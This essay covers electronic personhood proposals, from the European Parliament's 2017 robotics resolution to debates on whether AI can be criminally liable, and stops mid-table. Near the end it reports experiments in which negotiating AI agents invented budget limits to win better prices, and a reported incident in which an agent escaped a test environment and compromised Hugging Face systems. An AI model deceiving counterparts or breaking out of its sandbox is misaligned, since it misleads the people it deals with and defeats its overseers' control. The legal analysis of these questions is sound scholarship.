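# Electronic personhood proposals and the criminal liability of AI

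## The European Parliament's 2017 proposal and the open letter against it

Electronic personhood is a proposed legal status under which an advanced robot or AI system would itself be liable for the harm it causes, roughly as a company is. The idea reached mainstream politics in February 2017, when the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider it. Lawyers and roboticists have argued since then about whether such a status would fill a gap in the law or let manufacturers and owners avoid paying for harm. There is also debate about whether an AI could ever be guilty of a crime, and whether it would first have to be a legal person.

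A legal person is anything to which a legal system gives rights or duties of its own. Human beings qualify, and so do companies, which can own property and appear in court in their own name. Not all legal persons have the same rights; a company can sue for a debt, for example, but cannot marry or vote.

Civil liability is the duty to compensate someone for harm. Criminal liability means that the state can convict and punish someone for an offence. An entity can have civil liability without criminal liability. In Germany, for example, a company can owe damages and the authorities can fine it, but no court can convict it of a crime.

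For most serious crimes, the prosecution must prove both a prohibited act and a guilty mind (*mens rea*), the mental state that the offence requires, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. Someone who takes the wrong umbrella by mistake, for example, is not guilty of theft. Civil claims often require proof of much less. Under strict liability, the claimant has to show only the damage and what caused it, not fault.

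### What the Parliament asked for

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) is a long resolution, with passages on drones, care robots, jobs and data protection. Electronic persons appear in one sub-paragraph, 59(f), the last of six options that Parliament asked the Commission to consider.

The Parliament argued for a new status in the recitals, the lettered reasons that come before the numbered requests. It first reasoned that the more autonomous a robot is, the less anyone can treat it as a simple tool of its manufacturer, owner or user (AB). Existing rules work when a victim can trace the harm to a particular human who could have foreseen and avoided it (AD), and product liability law applies to robots as it does to other goods (AE). But where a robot makes autonomous decisions, the traditional rules "will not suffice", because they would not identify who has to pay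 (AF). Machines that negotiate and conclude contracts raise a similar problem (AG). The last two recitals concern the EU's 1985 directive on product liability. A claimant under it had to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them (AH), and a robot that learns from its own experience may cause harm that nobody could have predicted (AI).

This is a decent argument for changing the law, but a much weaker one for creating electronic persons. The Parliament conceded in recital AD that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does, and strict liability does not depend on foresight. A legislature worried about unpredictable robots could therefore make whoever sells or runs them strictly liable, without creating electronic persons. Recital AH also understates the scope of the 1985 directive, which covered any product less safe than people are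 entitled to expect, including those with bad designs or missing warnings. The directive's real weakness with learning machines was that a producer escaped liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, a defence the recitals do not mention.

The definition of a smart robot also fits poorly with the Parliament's case, which rests entirely on learning. In paragraph 1, the Parliament made self-learning an "optional criterion" but required "at least a minor physical support". The definition could therefore cover a robot that learns nothing, but not a self-taught program without a body.

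The six options in paragraph 59 were these:

- (a) compulsory insurance for certain categories of robot, which producers or owners would take out, as with cars;
- (b) a compensation fund with uses beyond covering uninsured damage;
- (c) limited liability for a manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who pays into a compensation fund or joins in insuring the robot;
- (d) a choice between one general fund and a separate fund for each category of robot;
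- (e) a public register linking each robot to its fund;
- (f) "in the long run", the status of electronic person for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would be "responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

Items (c) and (f) are separate, though critics of electronic personhood often treat them as one idea. Under (c), a manufacturer could cap its liability by paying into a fund, without the robot becoming a legal person. This would be a liability shield, an arrangement that keeps the consequences of harm away from the people who caused or profited from it. Under paragraph 52, however, no future law should restrict compensation merely because the agent was not human, except for property damage. A cap could therefore apply to damage to a car but not to a person's injuries.

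Option (f) neither removes anyone's liability nor preserves it. The Parliament did not say whether a victim could sue both the manufacturer and the electronic person, only the robot, or the manufacturer only once the robot's money had run out. Much of the later dispute is about what the rule should be.

### How the wording changed

Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg Social Democrat, was the member in charge of the file, and her first version was bolder. Delvaux (2016), in *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a draft dated 31 May, proposed electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations", including the obligation to pay for damage, and did not use the words "in the long run". In the recitals she called it "more and more urgent" to settle whether robots should have a legal status, and asked whether they were natural persons, legal persons, animals, objects or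 something new.

The wording changed in the Legal Affairs Committee, between that draft and the committee's vote on 12 January 2017. The committee approved the text in Delvaux (2017), *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, by 17 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions. Its paragraph 59(f) matches the adopted version word for word. It no longer mentioned rights, it added "in the long run", and it changed "applying electronic personality" to "possibly applying". It is hard to identify which member's amendment made these changes, because the file has 926 amendments according to Parltrack, a website that collects the Parliament's procedural documents. In October 2016 Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, had advised the committee in a commissioned study, *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, to drop robot personality altogether,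 but members did not go that far.

In Delvaux's draft, the compensation fund would "not only" cover uninsured damage but would also handle money in the robot's interest, such as investments, donations and payments for its services. Members deleted the second function but left the words "not only" in 59(b). The deletion matters because an electronic person that owes damages needs money to pay them, and the deleted passage was where the draft let a robot earn some.

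The other edit concerns who is responsible for an autonomous robot. Delvaux's draft reduced other parties' responsibility as the robot's autonomy or capacity to learn grew, which is close to what critics of personhood fear. Paragraph 56 as adopted drops that reduction and makes the trainer more responsible as the robot's autonomy and the length of its training increase. Members also added that "at least at the present stage" responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot.

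The full Parliament then came close to deleting 59(f). The Polish edition of the minutes, the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), records identical amendments to delete it, one from a group of more than 38 members and one from the Eurosceptic EFDD group. They failed by 285 votes to 313, with 20 abstentions. The same day, members voted to delete a seventh option, on collective claims by consumers, and a recital that raised the idea of a tax on robots' work. Delvaux was unhappy with the result, and Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* quotes her complaint that a "coalition of the right" was refusing an open debate.

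The European Parliament adopted the resolution as a whole by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, according to the minutes and the press release, which EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence MEPs call for EU wide liability rules* (2017) reprinted. *Civil law rules on robotics*, the Parliament's own online summary, wrongly gives the result as 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. The figure of 451 appears in the minutes two lines above the final tally, for a separate vote on a single expression in recital AD, "strictly" in the English version, which says that humans could be strictly liable for their robots.

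The resolution is not binding. EU Reporter notes that the Commission could refuse the Parliament's requests if it gave its reasons. The Parliament chose in recital Y to start with civil liability, and none of the requests that followed proposed that a robot should face prosecution or punishment. An electronic person under 59(f) would have been liable for damages. The resolution does not address whether it could also have been a defendant in a criminal court, and liability for damages does not settle the question, because a person can owe damages without having a guilty mind.

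### The open letter of April 2018

Fourteen months after the vote, 156 specialists in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics wrote to the Commission about 59(f). Nevejans organised the letter, and by 8 June 2018 it had 257 signatories. They favoured European rules on robotics and objected only to this option.

The open letter argued that the Parliament had justified the new status by falsely claiming that liability for damage would be impossible to prove. It also said the Parliament had overrated even the most advanced robots, misunderstood unpredictability and self-learning, and taken its picture of robots from science fiction and sensational press announcements. The last charge has some basis, since recital A opens with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion and the Golem of Prague. The charge about capabilities was fair in 2018, but robots were bound to improve, and it only partly answers a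 proposal meant for "the long run". Both sides overstated the problem of proof in opposite directions. Tracing harm to a human through a self-learning system can be hard and expensive without being impossible, and the EU later legislated on roughly that assumption.

The signatories went on to argue that no existing model of legal status would fit a robot, and they took three in turn.

The letter's signatories objected that a robot given legal status on the model of the **natural person** would hold human rights, including dignity, integrity, pay and citizenship, in conflict with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. This would be a strong objection to such a proposal, but no one had made one. Delvaux had compared the status to that of a company, in an interview the Parliament published in January 2017, and had limited it to compensation. Companies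 can own property and make contracts without having a right to dignity, so a robot could in principle have only a duty to pay compensation. The worry was less far-fetched then than it looks now, because Saudi Arabia had announced citizenship for a robot called Sophia in October 2017. The phrase "specific rights" in the 2016 draft had also given grounds for it, but those words had been removed more than a year before the letter.

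The company model fails, according to the letter, because a company has human beings who represent and direct it, and a robot does not. This objection matters most because Delvaux had the company in mind as the comparison. But legislatures can provide human representatives, as New Zealand did in March 2017 when it made the Whanganui River a legal person and gave it two human guardians to act in its name. The objection is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the letter. If manufacturers and operators are behind a robot, as the signatories believed, they could direct an electronic person much as directors run a company. If nobody is, the Parliament was right to worry about finding someone to pay. A narrower version of the objection is sound. A company is useful because people put money into it and make decisions through it, whereas an electronic person would have only the money that someone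 chose to give it.

The third model the signatories rejected was the **trust**, a common-law arrangement in which one party holds property for the benefit of another. They objected that it was very complex, didn't solve the liability problem, and would still need a human trustee in the last resort. Complexity is a weak reason, because banks and families run trusts every day. The objection about the trustee is stranger, since the signatories wanted a human to answer in the last resort. It works better as an argument that personhood is unnecessary, which options (a) to (e) already suggested. In English law a trust is not a legal person, and if a trustee manages the robot's fund and answers for it, the robot doesn't need to be one either.

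Ugo Pagallo, a legal philosopher at the University of Turin, argued in *Vital, Sophia, and Co.* (2018) that the debate had confused full legal personhood with legal agency, the more modest capacity to do things with legal effect, such as concluding a contract. He agreed with the signatories that lawmakers should rule out full personhood for the foreseeable future, but he wanted them to take new forms of accountability seriously. His model was the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master let a slave trade with. People who dealt with the slave could claim against the master up to the value of the fund. The master's liability was limited even though the slave was not a person in Roman law, which shows how little a limit on liability depends on personhood. The letter's list of three models leaves out this arrangement, which is the one most worth debating.

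Delvaux's reply was mild. She told Politico in April 2018 that she was still unsure whether electronic personality was a good idea, but was increasingly convinced that existing law could not cope with self-learning machines and wanted every option considered. This was consistent with paragraph 59, but it meant that the chief sponsor of electronic persons was by then defending the right to discuss them rather than the idea itself. Nevejans warned that manufacturers would shed their responsibility, a danger that Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had analysed in a paper the year before.

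### What the EU did instead

The Commission never took up paragraph 59(f). In its communication *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, of 25 April 2018, it promised ethical guidelines and guidance on the product liability directive, but did not propose legal personality for robots. It then asked a group of outside experts to examine the liability question.

Their report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), gives the clearest official reasons for dropping the idea. The experts found that harm from even fully autonomous technology can generally be traced to risks created by existing persons, and that where it cannot, new duties for those persons are a better answer than a new kind of person. They also argued that an electronic person would be worth suing only if it had assets. Giving it a fixed fund would in effect cap liability. Victims would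 then try to reach the people behind it, as creditors do when they ask a court to pierce a company's corporate veil, and would end up pursuing the same defendants as before. This argument is better than any of the three in the open letter, because the experts grant that an electronic person is possible and ask what a victim would gain from one. As they acknowledged, their argument is limited to liability, and they took no position on the future of company law.

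The Parliament reversed itself in October 2020 in a resolution on civil liability for AI, which passed by 626 votes to 25 with 40 abstentions. Members wrote that AI systems did not need legal personality, since the harm they do nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. They admitted that tracing a particular harm to a particular human decision might be impossible in practice, the difficulty that had led to 59(f). This time they proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk systems, with compulsory insurance, which had been option (a) in the 2017 proposal.

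Even that did not become law in the form they wanted. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a more cautious AI Liability Directive, which would have left fault as the basis of a claim but helped claimants prove it. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. Governments and members of the Parliament could not agree on it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year.

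The remaining measure is the new Product Liability Directive of 2024, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026 and which applies to products that reach the market after that date. It addresses several of the complaints made in 2017 without creating a new legal person. Software, including AI systems, now counts as a product. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when judging whether it is defective, and a manufacturer cannot escape liability for a defect because it arose later through software or updates under the manufacturer's control. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both once the claimant has shown that they are likely. However, only natural persons can claim, and the directive does not cover damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes.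 It also keeps the defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, though member states may exclude that defence within limits. If the defence succeeds, the victim of a robot whose behaviour nobody could have foreseen may still receive no compensation, which is the case Delvaux started from.

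## Bryson, Diamantis and Grant on electronic persons as a liability shield

The argument that electronic persons would become liability shields comes mainly from *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). The computer scientist Joanna Bryson wrote it with the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant in the months after the Parliament's vote. They accepted that a legislature could make a robot a legal person, but objected that paragraph 59(f) would give people a new way to avoid paying for harm, with no moral gain.

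### What making a legal person involves

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant argued that legal personality is a fiction, because a legal system treats something as a person when that is useful, whatever the thing is really like. American courts have long described companies this way. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, became a person in international law because a group of states treated it as one in a 1930 convention. On this view, a robot doesn't need to be intelligent to have legal personality, and being intelligent doesn't entitle it to that status.

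A legal person can also have some legal rights and duties without having all of them. American companies have most constitutional rights, but not the right against self-incrimination. The International Court of Justice advised that the United Nations could bring an international claim without having all the rights and duties of a state. Bryson and her co-authors concluded that a legislature should choose a robot's rights and duties one by one, because courts would otherwise have to guess what "legal personality" included.

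A legal right or duty may make no difference in practice. Ecuador's constitution gives rights to nature, and because nature can't go to court, it also lets anyone in the country sue on nature's behalf. In 2011 private citizens used that power to stop a road expansion that was damaging a watershed. Duties also need a means of enforcement. More than 50 years passed between the advice that the United Nations could bring claims and the confirmation that it could be responsible for its own breaches, and in 2017 there was still no reliable procedure for suing an international organisation.

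Bryson, Diamantis and Grant judged whether robots should be persons partly by the purposes of a legal system, which they took to be furthering the material interests of the legal persons it recognises and enforcing moral rights and duties that are weighty enough. They held that the law should prefer humans when their moral rights conflict with equally weighty moral rights of other entities. They admitted that this was a mild form of speciesism.

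They then argued that there was not yet any moral obligation to grant AI personhood. Robots in 2017 did not pass any plausible test of moral standing, and nobody was obliged to build robots that would. Even if robots acquired moral rights, lawmakers would have to check for conflicts with the legal rights of existing persons before granting robots legal rights. The paper's argument about liability shields doesn't depend on these claims, so a reader could accept it while disagreeing about robots' moral status.

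### The Tin Council and the Cayuga claims

The abuse that worried Bryson, Diamantis and Grant most was people using an artificial person to escape the consequences of their own conduct. They expected that, if electronic persons existed, people would design robots for activities that carry a high legal risk. Their main example was the International Tin Council, an organisation of states that bought and sold tin to influence its price. They described its aim as cornering the world market, although its official job was to keep prices stable. The Council ran up debts while its prospects looked good, then the tin price collapsed and it became insolvent.

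According to the paper, the creditors couldn't sue the Council in an English court, and it had no money to pay them anyway. They sued the member states instead, but the House of Lords rejected the claim in 1989. The creditors' contracts were with the Council, which had the legal capacities of a company under English law, and the judges found no rule of English or international law that made the members of such a body liable for its debts. The creditors had to rely on the states to pay voluntarily, and the states later settled for part of what was owed.

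An arbitral tribunal had taken the opposite course in 1926. Britain had brought a claim against the United States on behalf of the Cayuga people living in Canada. The Cayuga tribe was a legal person in New York but not in international law, which the tribunal had to apply, so strictly there was no claimant. The tribunal looked behind the tribe's legal form and dealt with the individual Cayuga. It could do this because the treaty governing the arbitration required it to apply equity, meaning general principles of fairness, as well as law.

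The contrast is less clear-cut than the paper suggests. The Cayuga tribunal looked behind a legal form to help the people it represented, whereas the Tin Council's creditors wanted a court to do so to make the Council's members pay, which is a much bigger step. The creditors also lost because the law did not provide for the members' liability. A legislature creating electronic persons could make owners liable by statute, so a court would not have to search for a principle. The case shows why such a statute would need careful drafting, but it does not show that every electronic person would be a liability shield.

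The usual remedy in company law is veil-piercing, but Bryson and her co-authors doubted that victims could rely on it to hold the people behind a robot liable. They quoted the American company lawyers Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, who wrote that veil-piercing, like lightning, is "rare, severe, and unprincipled".

Veil-piercing also requires a person behind the legal entity, and an advanced robot might go on acting with no human directing it. The other abuse Bryson, Diamantis and Grant predicted was a robot that violates people's rights with nobody able to answer for it. It would be unclear who should represent the robot in court. Its makers could put money in an account for it, but the money could run out. A human who can't pay damages may still face other sanctions, from an apology to prison. They thought these would be unavailable or useless against a robot, and they called the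 likely result a "legal black hole".

This second argument proves less than they thought. If nobody directs the robot or is liable for it, the victim is no better off when the robot is a thing rather than a legal person. Personhood leaves the victim worse off only if it replaces a claim against the maker or owner, or gives the robot rights it can use against people.

### What a cap on losses does to precautions

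A liability shield affects how much harm occurs as well as who pays for it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a robot has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000,000, and a precaution costing 40,000 would cut that chance to 2%. The precaution would reduce the expected harm from 100,000 to 20,000, a saving of 80,000, so it is worth taking.

Now suppose the robot is an electronic person that holds 50,000, and its owner can lose that sum and no more. The precaution cuts the owner's expected loss from 5,000 to 1,000, so an owner who looks only at the money won't spend 40,000 on it. Skipping it leaves the owner 36,000 better off and adds 76,000 to the expected harm that nobody compensates. If the fund were 500,000, the owner would break even on the precaution, but a victim would still recover only half of the loss.

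People are also tempted to use ordinary companies as liability shields. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (2020) that the law accepts this because limited liability encourages investment, and adds safeguards such as "Ltd" in the company's name and veil-piercing in cases of abuse. He also points out a problem with piercing an AI's veil. If a human is manipulating the AI to avoid liability, the AI probably did not deserve separate personality in the first place.

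AI entities may be harder to control than companies, according to an economic model by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, as described in the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Because AI entities cost almost nothing to create, an owner can split a business among many of them, each with very little money. To extend the illustration, suppose an owner has ten robots and 500,000. If one company holds them all, the victim of any one robot can claim against the full 500,000. If the owner instead puts each robot in its own electronic person with 50,000, the victim can claim against only that 50,000. Capital requirements that apply to each entity separately therefore become ineffective.

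The next problem Zucca raises is that many entities may run on the same underlying model. Insurance works by pooling risks that rarely cause losses at the same time, but one defect in a shared model could cause harm through all of these entities at once. The model's developer is best placed to prevent that, yet under current rules it bears only a small fraction of the harm. Zucca compares this to securitisation, in which a lender sells its loans and others bear the losses. Lenders who do this must keep at least 5% of the risk. An AI developer would have to bear nearly all of the loss that the firms deploying its model can't pay. If outsiders can't observe its safety work, it would have to bear the full harm its defects cause.

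Capital rules borrowed from insurance wouldn't solve this. Insurance regulation uses a 99.5% standard, which requires roughly enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. A shared failure rarer than that can fall outside the calculation, so the developer gains almost nothing by preventing it.

Zucca proposes adding up liability across all entities under common control, making developers liable for defects in their models and requiring them to hold capital against that liability, and judging capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by solvency. These remedies would particularly help with the splitting problem. They would also return most of the liability to existing companies, leaving the electronic person a much smaller role.

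### The case for a funded defendant

The best argument for electronic persons is that a victim may otherwise have nobody to sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Google DeepMind employees, describes an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner has died. If the agent then causes harm, there is a responsibility gap, meaning that no human or company meets the conditions for liability. The law could require every AI to have a human sponsor, but Leibo and colleagues object that sponsors die, disappear or hide behind shell companies.

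They would make the AI itself answerable. It would have to register and hold capital or insurance in a "digital peculium", modelled on the Roman slave's trading fund. A court could seize its money, or end its right to do business by cancelling its registration. They recognise that a sanctioned agent could copy itself and start again under a new name, as some owners of failed businesses do. Registrars would therefore have to verify an agent's code and operator, and could demand a deposit that the agent would forfeit for violations.

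Their precedent is the ship, which a claimant can sue under maritime law and have sold to pay the judgment. This helps when the ship's owner is abroad or unknown. But Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, argue that such cases let a court reach property whose owner is absent and do not make the ship a person. In 1828, for example, the United States brought a case against 422 casks of wine. If their reading is right, and it seems the better one, a court could seize an ownerless AI's funds without giving the AI any legal status.

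Insurance is the strongest part of the proposal. In the illustration above, an insurer covering the full 1,000,000 would charge about 100,000 without the precaution and 20,000 with it, before adding its own costs. The owner would then have good reason to take the precaution, and a victim would receive full compensation. This works only if the insurer can check what the owner has done. Insurance works equally well when the owner buys the policy, as drivers do. Chesterman concludes that an AI's personality would be a "mere formality" if a central fund paid its damages.

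The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, calls personhood a "perhaps radical" option in its discussion paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Law* (2025) and makes no proposals for reform. Its example of a possible liability gap is a thoroughly tested household robot that injures an infant for reasons nobody can establish. The defendants might argue that they had taken every reasonable precaution, or that the harm was unforeseeable, although English courts can treat even a very small risk as foreseeable. The Law Commission also notes that the law already leaves some harm without a liable party, so a gap is not always a defect.

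The paper lists separating developers from liability as an argument both for and against personhood, since it could encourage innovation but also serve as a liability shield. I think the real choice behind many personhood proposals is who should bear losses, which a legislature can decide without discussing what an AI is. The Law Commission expects that AI systems whose owners had limited liability would need something like the duties of English companies, which must register, name the people who control them and file accounts.

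Other recent proposals differ in how much human involvement they keep. Arbel and co-authors (2026) suggest an "A-corp", a company owned by humans and run by AIs that holds property and goes to court in its own name. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, argues for limited legal personhood as a practical response to responsibility gaps, without waiting to find out whether AI is conscious. The A-corp at least leaves victims a human owner to pursue, but whether that helps them depends on how far the owner is liable.

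Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, still thinks that no state should give AI legal personality for now. In his view, most states could do so, but none has to. He prefers traceable code, strict duties of oversight and compulsory financial security. He is open to corporate structures for AI if any limit on liability is transparent and follows ordinary company rules. This is fairly close to what Leibo and colleagues want for an AI with a known owner.

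In *The Rights Monster* (2026), neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, reject the idea much more firmly, arguing that personhood for frontier AI would be unjustified and disastrous. They argue that human-like rights require consciousness, which they think current neural networks probably lack. That argument, like the open letter's point about human rights, has little force against a status that consists only of a duty to pay. Their concerns about machine corporations and losing control of AI are more relevant here, because an AI needs property to pay damages and can also spend that property on other things. Their recommendations include keeping natural persons in control and registering AI systems, so registration has support on both sides.

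### Which of the 2017 objections good design could meet

A careful statute could address many of the problems Bryson, Diamantis and Grant predicted. It could name a human or company to represent the electronic person in court, and say who may sue it. Compulsory insurance would cover claims up to the policy limit, avoiding the problem in the Tin Council case of a defendant that could not pay, and the robot could not spend the cover as it could spend a bank balance. The statute could keep owners and manufacturers liable alongside the robot so that they could not use it as a shield. It could also prevent them from reducing their liability by splitting it among entities under common control, by adding it up across those entities, at least where the regulator can find out who controls them.

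The hardest case is still a robot with no human behind it. Registration and insurance help only if somebody complies, and the operators who most need a liability shield have the least reason to register. A fault shared by many robots could also cause losses that exceed every insurance policy at once. Well-designed rules therefore work best when there is already a solvent owner or developer to regulate, but victims in those cases have the least need for an electronic person.

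The 2017 paper draws mostly on civil and international law, and its conclusions don't automatically apply to criminal law. Limited liability protects shareholders from a company's debts, but it doesn't protect a director who commits fraud from prosecution. An electronic person's fund would not by itself protect its owner from prosecution either. A defendant might still try to escape a charge by blaming the AI. In a 2018 blog post, Bryson argued that whoever lets an AI operate autonomously should be the one fined or jailed when it breaks the law, because no penalty a court can impose would matter to the machine. For most serious crimes, however, a prosecutor would also have to prove that this person had a guilty mind, and the decision to switch on an AI may not be enough to prove that.

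## Whether an AI must be a legal person to be guilty of a crime

If no human behind a harmful AI had a guilty mind, a prosecutor might want to charge the AI, but the wording of most criminal statutes rules that out. Offences typically apply to "a person who" or "whoever" does something, and those words cover human beings and usually companies, but not software. A legislature could extend these offences to AI, and making AI a legal person would be one way to do it.

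Legal personhood determines only whether a criminal statute applies to an AI. To be convicted, the AI would also have to meet the elements of the offence, including any guilty mind it requires. Even then, the state would need a reason to punish it. A newborn baby is a legal person, but no court could convict one of theft, because a baby can't form the required intention and punishing it would achieve nothing.

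### What companies needed besides personhood

Companies could own property and sue for centuries before courts would convict them of crimes that require intention. Courts hesitated because a company has no mind and acts only through people. In *New York Central v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railway whose managers had given a sugar shipper illegal rebates. Congress had made employees' acts within the scope of their jobs count as the railway's own, and the court held that their knowledge and purposes could count as the railway's too.

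In a 1987 case about unreported cash withdrawals, a US appeals court let a jury treat a bank as knowing what its employees collectively knew. Germany never adopted this rule, which is why companies cannot be guilty of crimes there.

An AI that became a legal person would be in the position companies were in before the law had rules for attributing people's intentions to them. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the legal scholars Abbott and Sarch suggest that a court could treat the intentions of an AI's developer, owner or user as the AI's own. But they admit that this helps least when it is most needed, which is when nobody intended the harm, because there is then no guilty mind to attribute to the AI. If a developer did intend the harm, the prosecutor can already charge the developer.

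### Duties without rights

According to Abbott and Sarch, a court could not convict an AI without legal personality, but that personality could consist solely of obligations. The AI would not need a right to own property or to sue.

In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, the legal philosopher Kurki (2019) treats legal personhood as a bundle of separable parts, such as protection from harm, ownership, the power to make contracts and liability to punishment. He rejects the usual definition of a legal person, partly because it would cover animals that welfare laws protect. On his account, an AI would normally need value in itself to hold protective rights, but it could owe duties without having such value. His precedent for separating duties from rights is the American South, which denied enslaved people nearly all legal rights but still held them criminally responsible.

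Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues take a similar position, under a different name, in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They would place legal duties directly on AI agents without making them legal persons, and would have developers build agents that refuse to break important laws. Kurki had objected to relying on obedient design because a programmer can decline to build it in. Still, a legal duty could be useful even if no court convicted an AI, because it would give regulators a standard to test agents against before release.

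The dispute over whether guilt requires personhood is mostly about how to define "legal person". An AI cannot be guilty of an offence until the law extends that offence to it. That extension automatically makes the AI a legal person if the term covers anything that owes a legal duty, but not if it requires a fuller set of rights and duties.

### Hallevy's three models and the responsibility gap

The best-known defender of convicting AI is Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli criminal law scholar. In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), he set out three models of liability:

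- perpetration through another, where a human uses the AI as an innocent agent, something without guilt of its own, and only the human is guilty;
- natural and probable consequences, where a programmer or user did not plan the offence but should have foreseen it;
- direct liability, where the AI itself is guilty because it meets every element of the offence.

Only direct liability requires any change in the AI's legal position. Hallevy, as quoted by Abbott and Sarch, thought that meeting the elements of a crime was enough to make "any entity — human, corporate or AI entity" criminally liable. He saw no substantive legal difference between convicting companies and convicting AI. His comparison leaves out the legislation and decades of court decisions it took to make companies liable.

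The two models for convicting humans cover most cases. Abbott and Sarch expect that prosecutors could trace almost all AI crimes to a person, but they imagine one that would leave a responsibility gap in criminal law. An AI that buys course materials for Harvard students learns from online discussions of engineering projects to order radioactive material, and has it delivered to student housing, where students die. The programmers took reasonable care and had lawful aims. They did not use the AI as an innocent agent, because they neither intended nor expected the harm. They were not negligent either, because no reasonable person would have foreseen it. Some offences, such as felony murder, make criminals liable for unforeseen deaths, but the programmers were not committing a crime.

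The gap could be wider when an AI hires people. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can pay humans to do physical tasks. A courier who unknowingly delivers something illegal is an innocent agent, and the guilty party is normally whoever arranged the delivery. If an AI arranged it and went beyond its user's instructions, the user may not be guilty either. Krook would fill the gap by making users and hired workers liable, in some cases without proof of fault. That seems harsh on a courier who had no reason to be suspicious.

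Looking at what the people who released the AI knew is a better way to narrow the gap. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) would attribute an AI's conduct to human principals and, in criminal law, ask whether releasing the AI was reckless. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal law, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, even if they did not foresee exactly how the harm would happen.

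Gervais and Nay support this with two experiments. In one, an AI agent had to build a web server while the software around it kept failing. In fifty trials it often changed its method and sometimes gave up, but never substituted a different goal. In the other, pairs of agents negotiated software licences 100 times, and some invented budget limits to get a better price, although nobody had told them to. Developers who know that agents behave like this will find it harder to say that the results surprised them. But the experiments don't prove awareness of any particular crime, and the server experiment showed persistence in a lawful task rather than in a crime such as hacking.

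Real incidents are stronger evidence of what developers can foresee. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, a briefing from the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, covers an incident that OpenAI reported in July 2026. An agent had escaped from a closed test environment and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Each such report makes it harder for a developer to claim that the next incident was unforeseeable.

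### Whether an AI can have a guilty mind

A legislature could avoid the question of a guilty mind by creating strict liability offences for AI. But even these normally require a voluntary act, which lawyers understand as a movement guided by a conscious mind. Abbott and Sarch suggest that a statute could get around this requirement by giving AI a duty to avoid certain harms, so that the offence would be failing to perform the duty.

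Abbott and Sarch's more ambitious answer is to define mental states by how a system behaves. Someone who intends a result, rather than merely foreseeing it, adjusts their conduct to make it more likely. A court could therefore ask whether a self-driving car was monitoring its surroundings for ways to hit a pedestrian and steering accordingly. An AI could count as knowing that a claim is true if it confirmed the claim when asked and changed its plans on learning that the claim was false. Abbott and Sarch offer these tests only as sketches and warn that the expert evidence could be prohibitively difficult or expensive.

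Juries also infer human defendants' intent from their actions, so the tests are less strange than they sound. Gervais and Nay agree that the law treats intent as a tool for assigning responsibility, and they think AI behaviour can meet many of the usual tests for intent. But they reject AI guilt because they think nobody can meaningfully blame or punish an AI. They therefore disagree with Hallevy less about whether an AI could meet the elements of an offence than about what purpose a conviction would serve.

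### What punishing an AI would achieve

Current AI systems are unlikely to be deterred by seeing another AI punished. Abbott and Sarch reply that the punishment could deter humans, because developers and owners would have a reason to build safer systems if a court could order a valuable one destroyed. This is true, but penalizing the owner would give the same incentive without convicting the AI. A fine on the AI itself could collect no more than the money its makers had given it.

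Conviction also expresses public condemnation, which may matter to victims. Abbott and Sarch take this seriously but worry about pretending that a machine is a wrongdoer on a par with a human. They also expect "rights creep", in which an AI that starts with only duties gradually gains rights, as American companies did. They conclude that punishing AI would be coherent, but that its drawbacks and the legal upheaval would outweigh its benefits.

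Abbott and Sarch would instead have the law designate a Responsible Person for each AI. For a commercial product this would be the manufacturer or supplier, and otherwise the owner, the developer or the user, in that order. The Responsible Person would have duties to supervise the AI and would commit a crime by breaching them negligently or recklessly. Someone who carried out every duty would be innocent even if the AI caused harm, so a gap in criminal liability would remain. Abbott and Sarch would leave compensation in such cases to civil liability or an insurance fund. This seems right, since victims can need compensation even when nobody deserves punishment.

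The public may not be satisfied with that. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, ran two studies with 3,559 participants in total. The main one surveyed 3,315 US residents, and a demographically representative sample of 244 produced similar results. Each participant in the main study read about a harmful act in medicine or war. The researchers randomly varied whether an AI program, a robot or a human had done it, and whether a human was supervising. Participants rated the agent on four-point scales, from 0 to 3:

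| Average rating | AI programs and robots | Humans |
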